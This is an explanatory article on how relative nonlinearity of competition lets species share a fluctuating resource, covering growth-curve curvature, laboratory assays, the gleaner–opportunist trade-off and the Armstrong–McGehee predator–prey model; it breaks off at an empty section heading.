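# Relative nonlinearity: how fluctuating resources can let competitors coexist, and how to tell whether they do

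## What relative nonlinearity is and what coexistence by it requires

Relative nonlinearity of competition is one explanation ecologists give for how two or more species can live on the same limiting resource without one driving out the rest. It applies when the resource fluctuates and the competitors' responses to it follow differently curved lines. One species does best when the resource is scarce but steady, while another gains more from periods of plenty. If each species, when common, makes the resource vary in a way that favors the other, both can persist where only one could in a steady environment.

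The competitive exclusion principle holds that a given number of species cannot coexist indefinitely on a smaller number of resources. In 1961 the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson asked how, then, dozens of species of phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae) can share a lake in which only a handful of nutrients run short. The upper water of a lake is well mixed, so the species can hardly divide it up by place. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, describe two answers that rely on change over time instead, relative nonlinearity and the storage effect.

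### Why a steady resource supports only one species

The basic quantity is the per capita growth rate, which is births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. A population of 1,000 with 80 births and 50 deaths in a week has a per capita growth rate of 0.03 a week. For a species that depends on one resource, this rate rises with the amount of resource available, and a plot of the rate against the resource level is the species' growth curve. Ecologists write R* for the resource level at which births equal deaths.

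If one species lives alone with its resource in constant conditions and the two settle down, the resource settles at that species' R*, because the population grows and eats more when the resource is above R* and shrinks and eats less when it is below. A newcomer with a higher R* cannot replace its losses at that level and dies out. A newcomer with a lower R* can move in and reduce the resource further, until the original species starves. The species with the lowest R* therefore excludes the others, regardless of its other traits.

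The mathematician Vito Volterra was apparently the first to derive exclusion from equations, in 1928. He assumed that each species' per capita growth rate rises linearly with the amount of resource, R, as bR − d, where b is births per individual per unit of resource and d is the death rate. He also assumed that the amount of resource available at any moment is a fixed maximum minus an amount that grows with the competitors' numbers. From these assumptions he proved that one species approaches a steady density and all the others approach extinction.

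The review *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) gives a short version of the reasoning, taken from the ecologists Peter Chesson and Nancy Huntly. If growth follows a straight line, bR − d, then R* is d/b, and dividing each species' growth rate by its own b gives R − R*. Subtracting one species' result from the other's cancels R and leaves only the difference between the two R* values, which is constant. For example, if both species have births of 0.02R and their death rates are 0.6 and 0.7, their R* values are 30 and 35. At 50 units of resource they grow at 0.4 and 0.3, and at 10 units they shrink at 0.4 and 0.5. The second species' growth rate is 0.1 lower at every resource level, so every ten units of time its numbers relative to its rival's fall to about 37% of what they were.

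When species' growth rates change linearly with the resource, fluctuations do not help the weaker competitor. Barabás and colleagues use this to challenge ecologists' long-held belief that disturbances keep species together simply by slowing exclusion. In their example of two species competing for nest sites, disturbance changes neither which species wins nor how fast it excludes the other.

Exclusion also follows for growth curves of any shape if the populations stay constant. Constant populations mean a constant resource level, and two species with different R* values cannot both break even at the same level. If the two values were identical, both species could persist at that level, but nothing would restore the mixture after a disturbance. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, report a general proof that stable coexistence at fixed densities is impossible when species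 outnumber resources.

Either assumption is enough for exclusion, but neither describes nature very well. If growth lines were straight, a species would grow ever faster as its food increased. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, call this biologically unreasonable because every species has a maximum growth rate even when resources are unlimited. Populations often don't stay constant either. Abrams and Holt (2002), in *The Impact of Consumer–Resource Cycles on the Coexistence of Competing Consumers*, cite a survey of 694 long-term records of animal populations in the Northern Hemisphere that found cycles in roughly 30%.

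Coexistence by this mechanism requires a resource that keeps fluctuating, as well as curved growth. Armstrong and McGehee proved that when there is one resource and its level is set directly by how many competitors are present, as with nesting space, the competitor with the lowest R* still wins whatever the curvature, because the system always settles to an equilibrium. The resource can keep fluctuating if it is a living prey population that regrows at its own pace, or if something outside the system keeps changing.

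### What fluctuation does to a curved response

Most consumers have a saturating response, meaning that their growth rate rises steeply at first as the resource becomes more abundant, then flattens. Microbiologists call this the Monod curve, and ecologists who study predation call it the Holling type II response. A predator, for example, needs time to handle each prey item, so the amount it eats does not keep rising in proportion to the amount of prey.

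Suppose a resource spends half its time at 10 units and half at 70, so that it averages 40. A species whose births per individual are R/(R + 10), where R is the resource level, has 0.50 at the low level and 0.875 at the high one, an average of 0.69. If the resource stayed at 40, the species would have 0.80, so the variation alone lowers its average births per individual by 0.11. A second species, whose births per individual are 0.02R, has 0.20 at the low level and 1.40 at the high one. These average 0.80, the same as it would have at a steady 40.

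This is Jensen's inequality. The average of a curved function differs from the function evaluated at the average. The average is lower if the curve flattens and higher if it bends upward, and the two are equal for a straight line. The saturating species' loss grows faster than the size of the swing, so it would lose only 0.008 if the resource alternated between 30 and 50 instead.

The lecture notes *More competitors than resources* explain why resource fluctuations reduce the average growth of a saturating consumer. It grows poorly when the resource is low and cannot make full use of it when it is high, so its gains at high resource levels do not make up for its losses at low ones. For a consumer with a linear response, the gains and losses cancel exactly.

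A saturating species therefore needs a higher average resource level in a variable environment than in a steady one. Armstrong and McGehee prove this with a drawing. If a population returns to its starting size after a full cycle, its average per capita growth rate over that cycle is zero. They draw the straight line that touches the growth curve at R*. Because the curve bends downward, it lies below the line at every other resource level, so the line's average height over the cycle is above zero. The average height of a straight line equals its height at the average resource level, and this line is above zero only at resource levels higher than R*. The average resource level must then be higher than R*. On average, a saturating species leaves more of a fluctuating resource unused than it would if the resource were constant, and a competitor may be able to live on the difference.

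### Residents and invaders

To find out whether competitors can coexist, ecologists ask what happens to each species when it is rare. They call a species at its usual abundance the resident. The invader is a species so rare that it has no effect on the resource, whether it is newly arrived or a long-standing member of the community that has declined by chance. The invasion growth rate is the invader's long-run average per capita growth rate while the resident is established. The resident's long-run average is zero by definition, since it is neither dying out nor growing without limit. If each of two species has a positive invasion growth rate against the other, the pair shows mutual invasibility, which ecologists usually take as the sign of coexistence.

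Mutual invasibility is a good but not infallible sign of coexistence. Johnson and Hastings point out that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A species that cannot grow from very low numbers, perhaps because its members cannot find mates, may still coexist with its competitors once it is abundant. An invader may also establish itself and then die out as the community shifts to a state that favours the old resident. Armstrong and McGehee describe a rock-paper-scissors case with three or more competitors, in which each species in turn recovers from near-extinction but the swings repeatedly bring all of them arbitrarily close to it. Using the invasion growth rate also means assuming populations so large that chance deaths cannot eliminate the invader.

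### The two requirements

Two competitors can coexist by relative nonlinearity only if their growth curves differ in curvature and each species, when common, creates the level of variability that favours the other.

"Relative" refers to the difference in curvature between the two curves. Barabás and colleagues show that the mechanism contributes nothing if both curves are straight or both bend in the same way.

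We can use the two species above to work out what a difference in curvature does without the matching feedback. If both have a death rate of 0.7, the saturating species has an R* of 23.3 and the straight-line species has an R* of 35. The saturating species is a gleaner, which does best when the resource is scarce and steady, while the straight-line species is an opportunist, which gains most from periods of plenty.

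In one case the resource holds steady, and in the other it spends half its time 30 units above its mean and half 30 units below. The resident brings the mean to the level at which its own growth averages zero. For the opportunist that level is 35 in both cases. For the gleaner it is 23.3 when the resource is steady and 41 when it fluctuates. The invasion growth rates follow.

| Resource when the gleaner is common | Resource when the opportunist is common | Opportunist's growth when rare | Gleaner's growth when rare | Outcome |
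|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | −0.23 | +0.08 | Gleaner wins |
| Swings | Swings | +0.12 | −0.10 | Opportunist wins |
| Swings | Steady | +0.12 | +0.08 | Both persist |
| Steady | Swings | −0.23 | −0.10 | Whichever is there first keeps the other out |

All four rows use the same growth curves. If the resource behaves the same way whichever species is common, the difference in curvature only determines which species wins. The gleaner excludes the opportunist when the resource swings by less than about 23 units to each side, and the opportunist excludes the gleaner when the swings are larger. Both persist only if the gleaner's presence makes the resource swing and the opportunist's presence dampens the swings. If this feedback is reversed, each species as resident creates the conditions that favor it most, so whichever establishes first excludes the other.

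The ecologist Richard Levins described this feedback in 1979 as "consuming the variance". The species that benefits from variation must also reduce it, just as a species that lives on a nutrient uses it up. In *More competitors than resources*, variation in the resource acts like a second resource. The opportunist's growth depends only on the average resource level, while the gleaner's depends on both the average and the variation. Because there are effectively two resources, the coexistence of two species is no longer puzzling.

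It is much harder to guess whether real competitors meet the feedback requirement than whether their growth curves differ. A gleaner can make the resource cycle by overexploiting it, which favors coexistence. But Johnson and Hastings also describe the opposite case, in which random changes in the resource's own birth and death rates cause the variation. The variation then tends to be larger when the resource is more abundant. A resident gleaner keeps the resource scarce and therefore steady, so the opportunist cannot invade. If such fluctuations are severe enough, the opportunist can still win, but they do not let both species persist.

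### Stabilizing and equalizing effects

Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, sorted the effects that favour coexistence into two kinds. Stabilizing effects help whichever species is rare, because they make each species limit itself more than it limits its competitor. Equalizing effects only shrink the fitness difference, which is one species' average competitive advantage over the other. ("Fitness" here describes a whole species competing in a given place, unlike in evolutionary biology.) Coexistence requires some stabilization, and a larger fitness difference requires more.

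A predator that mainly kills the stronger competitor raises that competitor's death rate and therefore its R*. By itself, this effect is equalizing, because it narrows the gap between the competitors but neither benefits from being rare. Differences in food preference are stabilizing. Chesson works through a standard model of competition for several foods in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*. In this model, two species whose diets overlap completely cannot coexist if one is even slightly fitter. If their diets overlap by two thirds, the fitter species must be more than one and a half times as fit to exclude the other.

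For species with one limiting factor, Barabás and colleagues scale each species' invasion growth rate by its sensitivity to that factor. They treat the average of the scaled rates as the strength of stabilization, and each species' departure from that average as its competitive advantage or disadvantage. If two species have scaled rates of 3 and −1, stabilization is 1 and the weaker species' disadvantage is 2. The weaker species goes extinct because its disadvantage is greater than the stabilization.

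Relative nonlinearity can act in both ways. If only the curvature requirement holds, fluctuations handicap the gleaner, which narrows or overturns its lead. If the feedback requirement holds too, fluctuations help whichever species is rare. The coexistence bandwidth, which is the range of one species' R* (or death rate) within which both species persist, is a convenient measure of how much the mechanism can achieve. In the example, where the resource fluctuates under the gleaner and stays steady under the opportunist, both species persist when the opportunist's R* is between 23.3 and 41. Below that range the opportunist excludes the gleaner, and above it the gleaner leaves too little resource for the opportunist to survive.

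The storage effect also needs fluctuations, but it arises because species do well under different environmental conditions, such as wet and dry seasons, and face the most competition when conditions favor them. A rare species escapes much of that competition, and it recovers if it can carry its gains through bad times, for example in long-lived adults or dormant seeds. Unlike relative nonlinearity, the storage effect does not require the species' growth curves to bend differently with the resource.

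### How the idea developed

In 1974 A. L. Koch published a computer simulation in which two predator species coexisted on a single prey species, although the environment was uniform in space and constant in time. The predators' numbers never settled. Armstrong and McGehee explained the result in a letter, *Coexistence of Two Competitors on One Resource* (1976). Koch had dropped two of Volterra's assumptions. His predators' growth was nonlinear, and his prey's abundance followed its own equation instead of being determined by the number of predators at each moment.

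A simulation cannot rule out that one predator would eventually have died out, but McGehee and Armstrong (1977) proved in *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion* that the predators can persist indefinitely. They constructed a region of population sizes that the system enters and never leaves, and in which no species comes near zero. In their 1980 review, they also explained the result intuitively, using a simulated pair of predators whose R* values were 100 and 110. The predator with the lower value drove the prey into cycles, and the average prey level over a cycle was high enough for the other predator to invade. From this and related results, they concluded that the exclusion principle applies in general only to coexistence at fixed densities.

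Other researchers had reached the same scenario independently in the late 1970s, and Levins's paper on variance as something a species can consume also dates from then. The name came later from Chesson, who in 1994 treated coexistence through consumer–resource cycles as a special case of what he called relative nonlinearity. Some recent work extends the term further. For example, in *Rainfall variability promotes coexistence mainly through fluctuating competition*, Lin and Chu (2026) apply it to year-to-year changes in how strongly plants compete.

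For a long time few ecologists thought the mechanism mattered much. Abrams and Holt noted in 2002 that two decades had passed without an empirical demonstration, and that ecologists generally seemed to consider consumer–resource cycles a very weak cause of coexistence. They thought it was too early to dismiss the mechanism. Chesson thought in 2000 that relative nonlinearity could do so little alone that it was best seen as a modifier of other mechanisms. Johnson and Hastings reply that its effect is generally this limited only under the random variation in birth and death rates that works against the opportunist, and that cycles or a fluctuating resource supply can do more.

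A test of whether relative nonlinearity keeps two competitors together begins with their growth curves, because the mechanism can't operate unless the curves differ in curvature. The next steps are to identify what causes the fluctuations and how each species changes them as a resident, and then to measure how each species grows when rare. Two positive invasion growth rates are evidence that the pair can coexist, but other mechanisms produce them too, so the share due to relative nonlinearity has to be calculated separately. The last step is to calculate how large a competitive gap that share can offset.

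## Measuring how each competitor's growth responds to the resource

To obtain the two growth curves, ecologists raise each species without its competitor at a range of resource levels, measure its growth rate at each level, and fit an equation to the results. The equation has to be able to match the curvature of the species' actual growth response, because every later step of the test depends on that curvature.

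### Equations for growth curves

A straight growth line has the form bR − d, as in Volterra's argument. The usual equation for a saturating curve is mR/(R + a) − d, where m is the maximum birth rate, which births approach as the resource increases, and d is the death rate. The half-saturation constant, a, is the resource level at which births reach half of m. The saturating species in the earlier examples has m = 1 and a = 10. An accelerating curve can take the form cR² − d, where c sets how quickly births rise.

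For a predator, the constants in the saturating equation depend on its behavior. Abrams and Holt derive the curve from the predator's attack rate while searching, its handling time per prey item and the number of offspring it produces per item. The half-saturation constant is 1 divided by the product of attack rate and handling time, and the maximum birth rate is offspring per item divided by handling time. A predator that handles its prey slowly therefore has a lower maximum birth rate and reaches half of it at a lower prey density.

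Straight and accelerating curves can only be approximations over a limited range, since every consumer has a maximum growth rate. A more realistic version of the accelerating curve is a sigmoid, which bends upward while food is scarce and flattens once it is plentiful. Jeschke, Kopp and Tollrian, in *Consumer-food systems*, argue that only filter feeders increase their intake linearly with food up to a threshold and then hold it constant.

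### Growth assays

Levasseur, Weber de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Warm-Loving Species Perform Well Under Limiting Resources*, ran one of the largest assays of this kind, on 19 populations of freshwater phytoplankton. They grew each population at eight levels of nitrogen, eight of phosphorus and eight of light. They repeated every level at six temperatures with four replicates, which gave 10,944 growth rates. (Researchers have also run growth assays on yeasts that live in flower nectar.)

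The algae first spent time at the test temperature and at a low or middling resource level, because nutrients stored in their cells could otherwise have kept them growing in water with almost none. A robot then put small samples into the wells of plastic plates, and an instrument measured the fluorescence of their pigments once or twice a day to estimate the amount of algae. While a population grows exponentially, its growth rate is the slope of the natural logarithm of its size against time. If fluorescence rises from 20 to 80 units in two days, the rate is ln(4)/2, or about 0.69 a day.

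Levasseur and colleagues fitted the saturating equation to the growth rates for each population, resource and temperature, which gave a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each parameter. They then calculated R*, which for a saturating curve is ad/(m − d). R* depends on losses in the place where the species compete, so they added an outside loss of 0.1 a day to represent processes such as sinking. The loss rate chosen can change R* a great deal. For example, a species with m = 1 and a = 10 has an R* of 4.3 if its death rate is 0.3, and 23.3 if its death rate is 0.7.

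Counts of a population over time give only births minus deaths. *High-throughput quantification of microbial birth and death dynamics using fluorescence microscopy* describes a way to distinguish the two under the microscope, which is most useful at low nutrient levels, where many cells die. The distinction matters for competition because cells use up nutrients when they divide, not when they die, so two populations with the same net growth rate can deplete the resource at different speeds.

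### Why curvature has to be compared relative to slope

Asking only which fitted curve bends more can give the wrong answer. Suppose that at resource level R a gleaner has a birth rate of R/(R + 10), an opportunist has a birth rate of 1.5R/(R + 41), and both have a death rate of 0.7. At 40 units of resource, the opportunist's curve bends more sharply. Its curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) is −0.00023, against −0.00016 for the gleaner. If the resource alternates between 30 and 50 rather than staying at 40, the opportunist's average birth rate also falls more, by 0.012 against 0.008.

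But the opportunist's curve is more than twice as steep, so a little extra resource makes up for its loss. The average resource level must rise by 1.2 units for the opportunist and 1.9 for the gleaner. These increases are the ones to compare because both species draw on the same resource, and each can persist only if the average level is high enough for it.

Dividing curvature by slope measures this. For a saturating curve with half-saturation constant a, the slope is ma/(R + a)² and the curvature is −2ma/(R + a)³, so the ratio is −2/(R + a). At R = 40, the ratio is −0.040 for the gleaner (a = 10) and −0.025 for the opportunist (a = 41). Multiplying the ratio by half the variance of the resource and dropping the minus sign gives the approximate rise in the average resource level that each species needs. With a variance of 100, the estimates are 2.0 units for the gleaner and 1.2 for the opportunist.

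| Form | Growth rate | R* | Curvature divided by slope | The same at R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | bR − d | d/b | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating, a = 10 | mR/(R + a) − d | ad/(m − d) | −2/(R + a) | −0.040 |
| Saturating, a = 41 | mR/(R + a) − d | ad/(m − d) | −2/(R + a) | −0.025 |
| Accelerating | cR² − d | √(d/c) | +1/R | +0.025 |

The positive value for the accelerating curve means that such a species can get by on a lower average when the resource fluctuates.

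Neither m nor d appears in the ratio for saturating curves, so two saturating species with the same half-saturation constant cannot coexist by relative nonlinearity, even if one has twice the other's maximum birth rate. The proof is the same as for straight lines. Dividing each species' growth rate by its own m gives two rates that differ only by a constant, so the species with the lower d/m wins however the resource fluctuates.

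The estimate from the ratio is reliable only for small fluctuations. When the resource swings 30 units above and below its average, the estimate using the ratio at the gleaner's R* of 23.3 is that the gleaner needs an average 27 units higher, but the exact figure is about 18. For swings this large, the growth rate has to be calculated by averaging the whole fitted curve over the resource levels that occur.

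### Where the curves cross

The gleaner and opportunist in this example have R* values of 23.3 and 35.9, and their growth curves cross at 52 units. The gleaner grows faster below 52 and the opportunist above it. If the resource never rises above 52, the gleaner outgrows the opportunist at every moment, so the opportunist can't persist despite its flatter ratio. Coexistence therefore requires the curves to cross within the range that the resource actually covers. Otherwise, the species with the higher curve wins.

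In the classic case the curves cross above both R* values, but they can also cross below them. Yamamichi and Letten (2022), in *Extending the gleaner–opportunist trade-off*, simulated a species that had both the lower R* and the higher maximum growth rate, yet coexisted with a competitor that declined more slowly when the resource was nearly gone. Growth rates of 2R/(R + 20) − 1 and 1.4R/(R + 50) − 0.5 have this pattern. The first species has the lower R* (20 against 27.8) and the higher maximum (1.0 against 0.9), but it declines twice as fast without any resource. The curves cross at about 13 units of resource, where both populations are shrinking.

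Yamamichi and Letten also found coexistence between species whose curves cross twice. One species, with a sigmoid feeding response, did better when the resource was very scarce or very abundant, and the other did better in between. Measuring only R* and the maximum growth rate is therefore not enough to rule coexistence in or out. Yamamichi and Letten suggest defining a gleaner as the species that wins in steady conditions and an opportunist as the one that benefits from fluctuations.

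### The gleaner–opportunist trade-off

Most work on relative nonlinearity nevertheless assumes a trade-off between the two numbers. A species that can live on little is supposed to grow slowly when there is plenty, and a fast grower is supposed to need more to survive. *Predator-Prey Dynamics Driven by Feedback between Functionally Diverse Trophic Levels*, for example, builds this trade-off into the traits of the prey and describes it as widespread in phytoplankton. The reasoning is that an organism has limited means to divide between finding food and processing it quickly. J. P. Grover, who studied competition among phytoplankton, apparently gave the trade-off its present name in 1990.

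According to Johnson and Hastings, Grover's experiments showed that a fluctuating nutrient supply changes how phytoplankton compete and sometimes allows coexistence. Comparisons of traits across phytoplankton species also give some support for this. In *A Three-Way Trade-Off Maintains Functional Diversity under Variable Resource Supply*, Edwards, Klausmeier and Litchman (2013) found a trade-off among maximum growth rate, competitiveness for scarce phosphorus and the ability to store phosphorus. A species can do well on two of these traits by doing badly on the third, so comparing only growth rate and R* may miss the trade-off.

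The main evidence against the trade-off comes from organisms that eat other organisms or organic matter. Kiørboe and Thomas (2020), in *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner-exploiter trade-off*, collected feeding rates for more than 500 species, from single-celled flagellates to large mammals. They compared each species' maximum clearance rate, which determines how much it catches when food is scarce, with its maximum ingestion rate, which is how much it can eat when food is abundant. The two rates rose together across species, whereas under the trade-off a species with a high value of one would have a low value of the other. The pattern held within every subgroup they examined, and correcting for body mass weakened it but did not reverse it.

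Kiørboe and Thomas concluded that species range from slow to fast, with the fast ones eating more at any food level. They think the drawback of being fast may be greater danger. In *Biodiversity hypothesis called into question* (2020), a University of Geneva press release, Thomas explains that an animal may get more food, whether food is scarce or abundant, because it takes more risks, and that it may be eaten as a result.

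Letten and Yamamichi replied in 2021 that coexistence depends on population growth rates, not feeding rates. The objection is serious because a species' growth also depends on how well it turns food into offspring and on its death rate. Suppose a slow species has births of R/(R + 10) and a death rate of 0.5, while a fast one has births of 3R/(R + 20) and a death rate of 1.5. The fast species takes in more at every resource level, just as Kiørboe and Thomas found. But its R* is twice as high (20 against 10), and it grows faster than the slow species only when the resource is above about 27 units. If fast species generally die sooner, as the argument about risk implies, species that lie on a slow–fast continuum in feeding could be gleaners and opportunists in growth.

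The feeding data also do not establish how much the curves differ in relative curvature. The half-saturation constant of a feeding curve is the maximum ingestion rate divided by the maximum clearance rate. If one species clears twice as much as another and can ingest three times as much, its constant is 1.5 times as large, so the curves differ in the ratio that the mechanism requires even though both rates are higher in the same species.

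Even so, the reply shows only that the trade-off could exist in growth rates. To confirm that it does, researchers need growth curves for many competing species. Yamamichi and Letten acknowledge that few such curves exist because the measurements take a long time, especially for long-lived plants and animals.

More recent evidence is mixed:

- *Linking Cell Size, Vmax and Km in Phototrophs and Chemotrophs* examines a related trade-off, in which microbes that can take up nutrients fastest need higher concentrations to reach half that speed. The expected cause is limited room on the cell surface for the proteins that carry nutrients inside. The trade-off does not hold consistently, perhaps because extra uptake sites can improve performance at both high and low concentrations.
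- *Trait trade-offs in phagotrophic microalgae*, a review of plankton that both photosynthesize and eat, finds no clear evidence for trade-offs of this kind, with one possible exception among ciliates.
- *Mechanisms Generating Dichotomies in the Life Strategies of Heterotrophic Marine Prokaryotes* concludes that the bacteria and similar microbes of the open sea do fall into two main types, with the SAR11 group and *Vibrio* as typical examples. It links the division to cell size and defense as well as to environmental disturbance, so the two types need not differ mainly in how they respond to nutrients.
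- CBIOMES's *The Hidden Dominance of Slow-Growing Bacteria*, a summary of a 2026 study from a marine modeling collaboration, reports that most bacteria in natural populations grow slowly. Slow growth alone does not make them gleaners, though. They would also have to survive on less than their competitors.

Given this evidence, researchers studying a particular pair of species have no good reason to assume the trade-off and should measure both species' curves.

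### Other reasons why curves bend differently

Competitors' growth responses can differ in curvature because the competitors adjust their behavior differently as food abundance changes. Abrams and Holt argue that these adjustments can turn small differences in the costs and benefits of foraging into large differences in the shape of the curve. A consumer that searches harder when food is plentiful can have an accelerating response, while one that searches less because it is already getting enough food has a response that flattens early.

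A consumer's total intake can accelerate as food increases, even if its intake per hour of foraging rises linearly. Suppose a consumer gains CR for each hour of foraging, where R is the amount of food, and loses qx² over x hours. Its net gain, CRx − qx², is greatest when x = CR/2q. It then takes in C²R²/2q, which rises with the square of the amount of food.

Switching between foraging methods has a similar effect. According to *To minimize foraging time, use high‐efficiency, energy‐expensive search and capture methods*, a predator short of time should use effective, high-energy methods when food is abundant and less effective, low-energy ones when it is scarce. If the low-energy method yields 0.01R − 0.1 and the high-energy one 0.03R − 0.5, the predator should switch at R = 20 units. Each method's line is straight, but the curve for a predator that always uses the better method bends upward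 at the switch.

Behavior during shortages also shapes the lower end of the curve. Toshniwal Paharia (2025), in *Ecological Dichotomy in Marine Bacteria During Starvation*, reports that some starving marine bacteria keep swimming to search for nutrients while others stop to save energy. Some ciliates have a second source of food because they carry photosynthetic algae. In *Fending for oneself or partnering up*, Flöder, Klauschies and colleagues grew these ciliates in competition with ciliates that only eat, in 48-day experiments. Pulses of food changed the population dynamics but not which species eventually won. The researchers suggest that differences in curvature may be one influence on how the species responded.

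### Common errors in measuring the curves

Many assays include too few low resource levels. A species with a = 10 already reaches 80% of its maximum birth rate at 40 units, so measurements at or above that level are of little use for estimating the steep part of the curve. If a researcher tests only 40, 80 and 160 units, the birth rate curves R/(R + 10) and 0.95R/(R + 5) differ by less than 0.05 at all three levels, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. But with a death rate of 0.7, R* is 23.3 for the first curve and 14 for the second.

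A fitted equation also produces values far outside the range of the data. The lowest nitrogen requirement that Levasseur and colleagues report is 0.03 micromoles per liter, but the lowest concentration they tested was 0.5. Extrapolating upward is just as risky. In the earlier example, where the resource alternates between 10 and 70 units, the straight-line opportunist averaged more births than the gleaner, 0.80 against 0.69. If the opportunist's births level off at 1.0, its average falls to 0.60 and the gleaner has the advantage.

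Laboratory curves may not apply in the field, even when the measurements are good. Temperature can change the ranking of competitors. In Levasseur and colleagues' assay, the population with the lowest nitrogen requirement changed with water temperature, and up to four different populations held that position. Grazing measurements in lakes showed a sigmoid response (Chow-Fraser and Sprules 1992, *Type-3 functional response in limnetic suspension-feeders*). In the few laboratory studies of freshwater copepods (small crustaceans), feeding leveled off at food concentrations 2.5 to 14 times as high as in the wild population Chow-Fraser and Sprules examined. For microbes, researchers also rarely know the nutrient concentration right next to the cells (*Effects of growth rate, cell size, motion, and elemental stoichiometry*).

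Growth can also depend on what the organisms have recently experienced. Nev, Lindsay and colleagues (2021; *Predicting microbial growth dynamics in response to nutrient availability*) predicted microbial growth much better when they let the parameters vary with the initial nutrient concentration than when they kept them fixed. When nutrient levels fluctuate over 30 seconds to an hour, *Escherichia coli* loses only 38% as much growth as its response to a single change would predict, because it adjusts to the fluctuations. A growth curve from steady cultures is therefore most reliable when the resource changes slowly enough for the organisms to keep up. For faster changes, the assay should include fluctuations like those the competitors face.

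## Testing coexistence when consumers cause the resource to cycle

When the resource is a prey population, a predator with a saturating response can drive it through repeated booms and crashes. To test whether two such predators can coexist, ecologists need to know how the prey population changes over time when each predator lives alone with it, and how fast the other predator's population would grow on average under those conditions.

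### The Armstrong–McGehee equations

In their 1980 example, Armstrong and McGehee paired a predator that has a saturating response with one that has a linear response. They made the second response linear only to keep the explanation simple. In the equations, N₁ and N₂ are the densities of the two predators, R is the density of the prey, and d/dt means the rate of change over time:

- Saturating predator: dN₁/dt = N₁[c₁h₁R/(R + a) − d₁]
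- Linear predator: dN₂/dt = N₂[c₂h₂R − d₂]
- Prey: dR/dt = R[r(1 − R/K) − h₁N₁/(R + a) − h₂N₂]

A saturating predator eats h₁R/(R + a) prey per unit of time, which approaches h₁ when prey are plentiful, while a linear predator eats h₂R. The constants c₁ and c₂ convert prey eaten into new predators, and d₁ and d₂ are death rates. The prey grow logistically, which means they multiply at rate r when scarce, multiply more slowly as they become crowded, and stop increasing at the carrying capacity, K.

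Armstrong and McGehee set c₁ = 0.3, h₁ = 0.5, a = 50 and d₁ = 0.1 for the saturating predator; c₂ = 0.33, h₂ = 0.003 and d₂ = 0.11 for the linear predator; and r = 0.1 and K = 300 for the prey. The saturating predator's growth rate is then 0.15R/(R + 50) − 0.10, which gives an R* of 100, and the linear predator's is 0.00099R − 0.11, which gives an R* of about 111.

The saturating predator is the gleaner. If the prey population stayed at 100, the gleaner's population would stay constant while the linear predator's declined at a rate of 0.011. The linear predator is the opportunist, and it grows faster than the gleaner when there are more than about 116 prey. At 250 prey, its growth rate is 0.14, compared with 0.025 for the gleaner.

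### Why a saturating predator can set off cycles

Suppose the gleaner lives alone with the prey. Their populations could in principle stay constant at 100 prey and 20 gleaners. At those densities, each prey animal's risk of being eaten is 0.067 per unit of time, which cancels the prey's own growth rate.

But this balance is unstable. If the prey rise to 110, the 20 predators can't increase their catch in proportion, so the risk to each prey animal falls to 0.0625. Crowding also slows the prey's growth, but only to 0.0633, so the prey keep increasing. If they fall to 90 instead, the risk rises to 0.071 while growth rises only to 0.070, so the prey keep falling.

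The predators react with a delay. They multiply while prey are plentiful, and by the time there are enough predators to stop the prey from increasing, there are more than the prey can support. The prey crash, most of the predators starve, the prey recover, and the cycle repeats.

A linear predator has no such effect, because it catches the same fraction of the prey however many there are. If the opportunist is the only predator and the prey increase from 111 to 121, each prey animal's risk of being caught stays at 0.063. Crowding lowers the prey's growth to 0.060, which is less than that risk, so their numbers fall back. The opportunist and its prey settle at constant densities from any starting point.

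Whether a saturating predator causes cycles depends on how strongly crowding restrains the prey. At the balance point, losses to predators equal r(1 − R/K). If R rises slightly, losses fall by r(1 − R/K)/(R + a) for each unit of extra prey, and growth falls by r/K. The disturbance grows if losses fall by more than growth does, which happens when K − R is greater than R + a. Since R equals R* at the balance point, the condition for cycles is

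K > 2R* + a.

For the gleaner, 2R* + a is 250, so it causes cycles when K is 300. If K were 240, prey pushed up to 110 would return to 100 instead of cycling. Enriching the prey's environment raises K, so it can start cycles without any change in the predator.

McGehee and Armstrong state a more general rule for cases where crowding has no effect near the balance point. The balance is unstable if a predator's catch rises less than proportionally as prey increase, and stable if it rises more than proportionally. By this rule, every saturating response makes the balance unstable. For example, when the gleaner's prey double from 50 to 100, its catch rises by only a third. A sigmoid response rises more than proportionally while prey are scarce, so a predator with one can keep the prey steady at low densities.

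### The condition for coexistence

When the opportunist is established, the prey stay at 111. This is more than the gleaner needs, so a few gleaners added to the system increase at a rate of 0.0034 per unit of time, doubling about every 200 units. The gleaner can invade whenever its R* is below the opportunist's.

When the gleaner is established, the prey cycle, and the opportunist's growth rate has to be averaged over the cycle. Because the opportunist's growth curve is a straight line, its average growth rate is c₂h₂ times the mean prey level, minus d₂. This is positive only if the mean prey level is above the opportunist's R*. The mean is certain to be above 100, since a saturating predator needs more prey on average when their numbers vary. Each predator can therefore invade the other if

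gleaner's R* < opportunist's R* < mean prey level over the gleaner's cycle.

How far the mean rises above 100 depends on the variance of the prey level.

Armstrong and McGehee checked the condition by simulation. They simulated the gleaner and prey until time 194, then added 0.01 units of the opportunist, which increased. Since its growth depends only on the mean prey level, the mean must have been above 111. All three species then settled into what looked like a regular cycle. The species reached the same cycle when the simulation started with the opportunist and prey at their steady state and a few gleaners were added.

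The mean prey level is lower once both predators are established. The opportunist can hold its numbers over the long run only if its average growth rate is zero, so the mean prey level must equal its R* of 111. As the opportunist spreads, it takes a constant fraction of the prey and damps the swings until the mean falls to that level. The remaining swings are just large enough to cancel the gleaner's advantage.

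In this model, saturation is enough to meet both requirements for relative nonlinearity, because it makes the gleaner do worse in a fluctuating environment and makes the gleaner cause the fluctuations. When an outside force drives the resource instead, nothing guarantees that the gleaner will create the conditions that suit its rival. But saturation makes the gleaner cause fluctuations only if K is high enough. At a K of 240, the two predators' growth curves are unchanged, but the gleaner wins.

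### Two saturating predators

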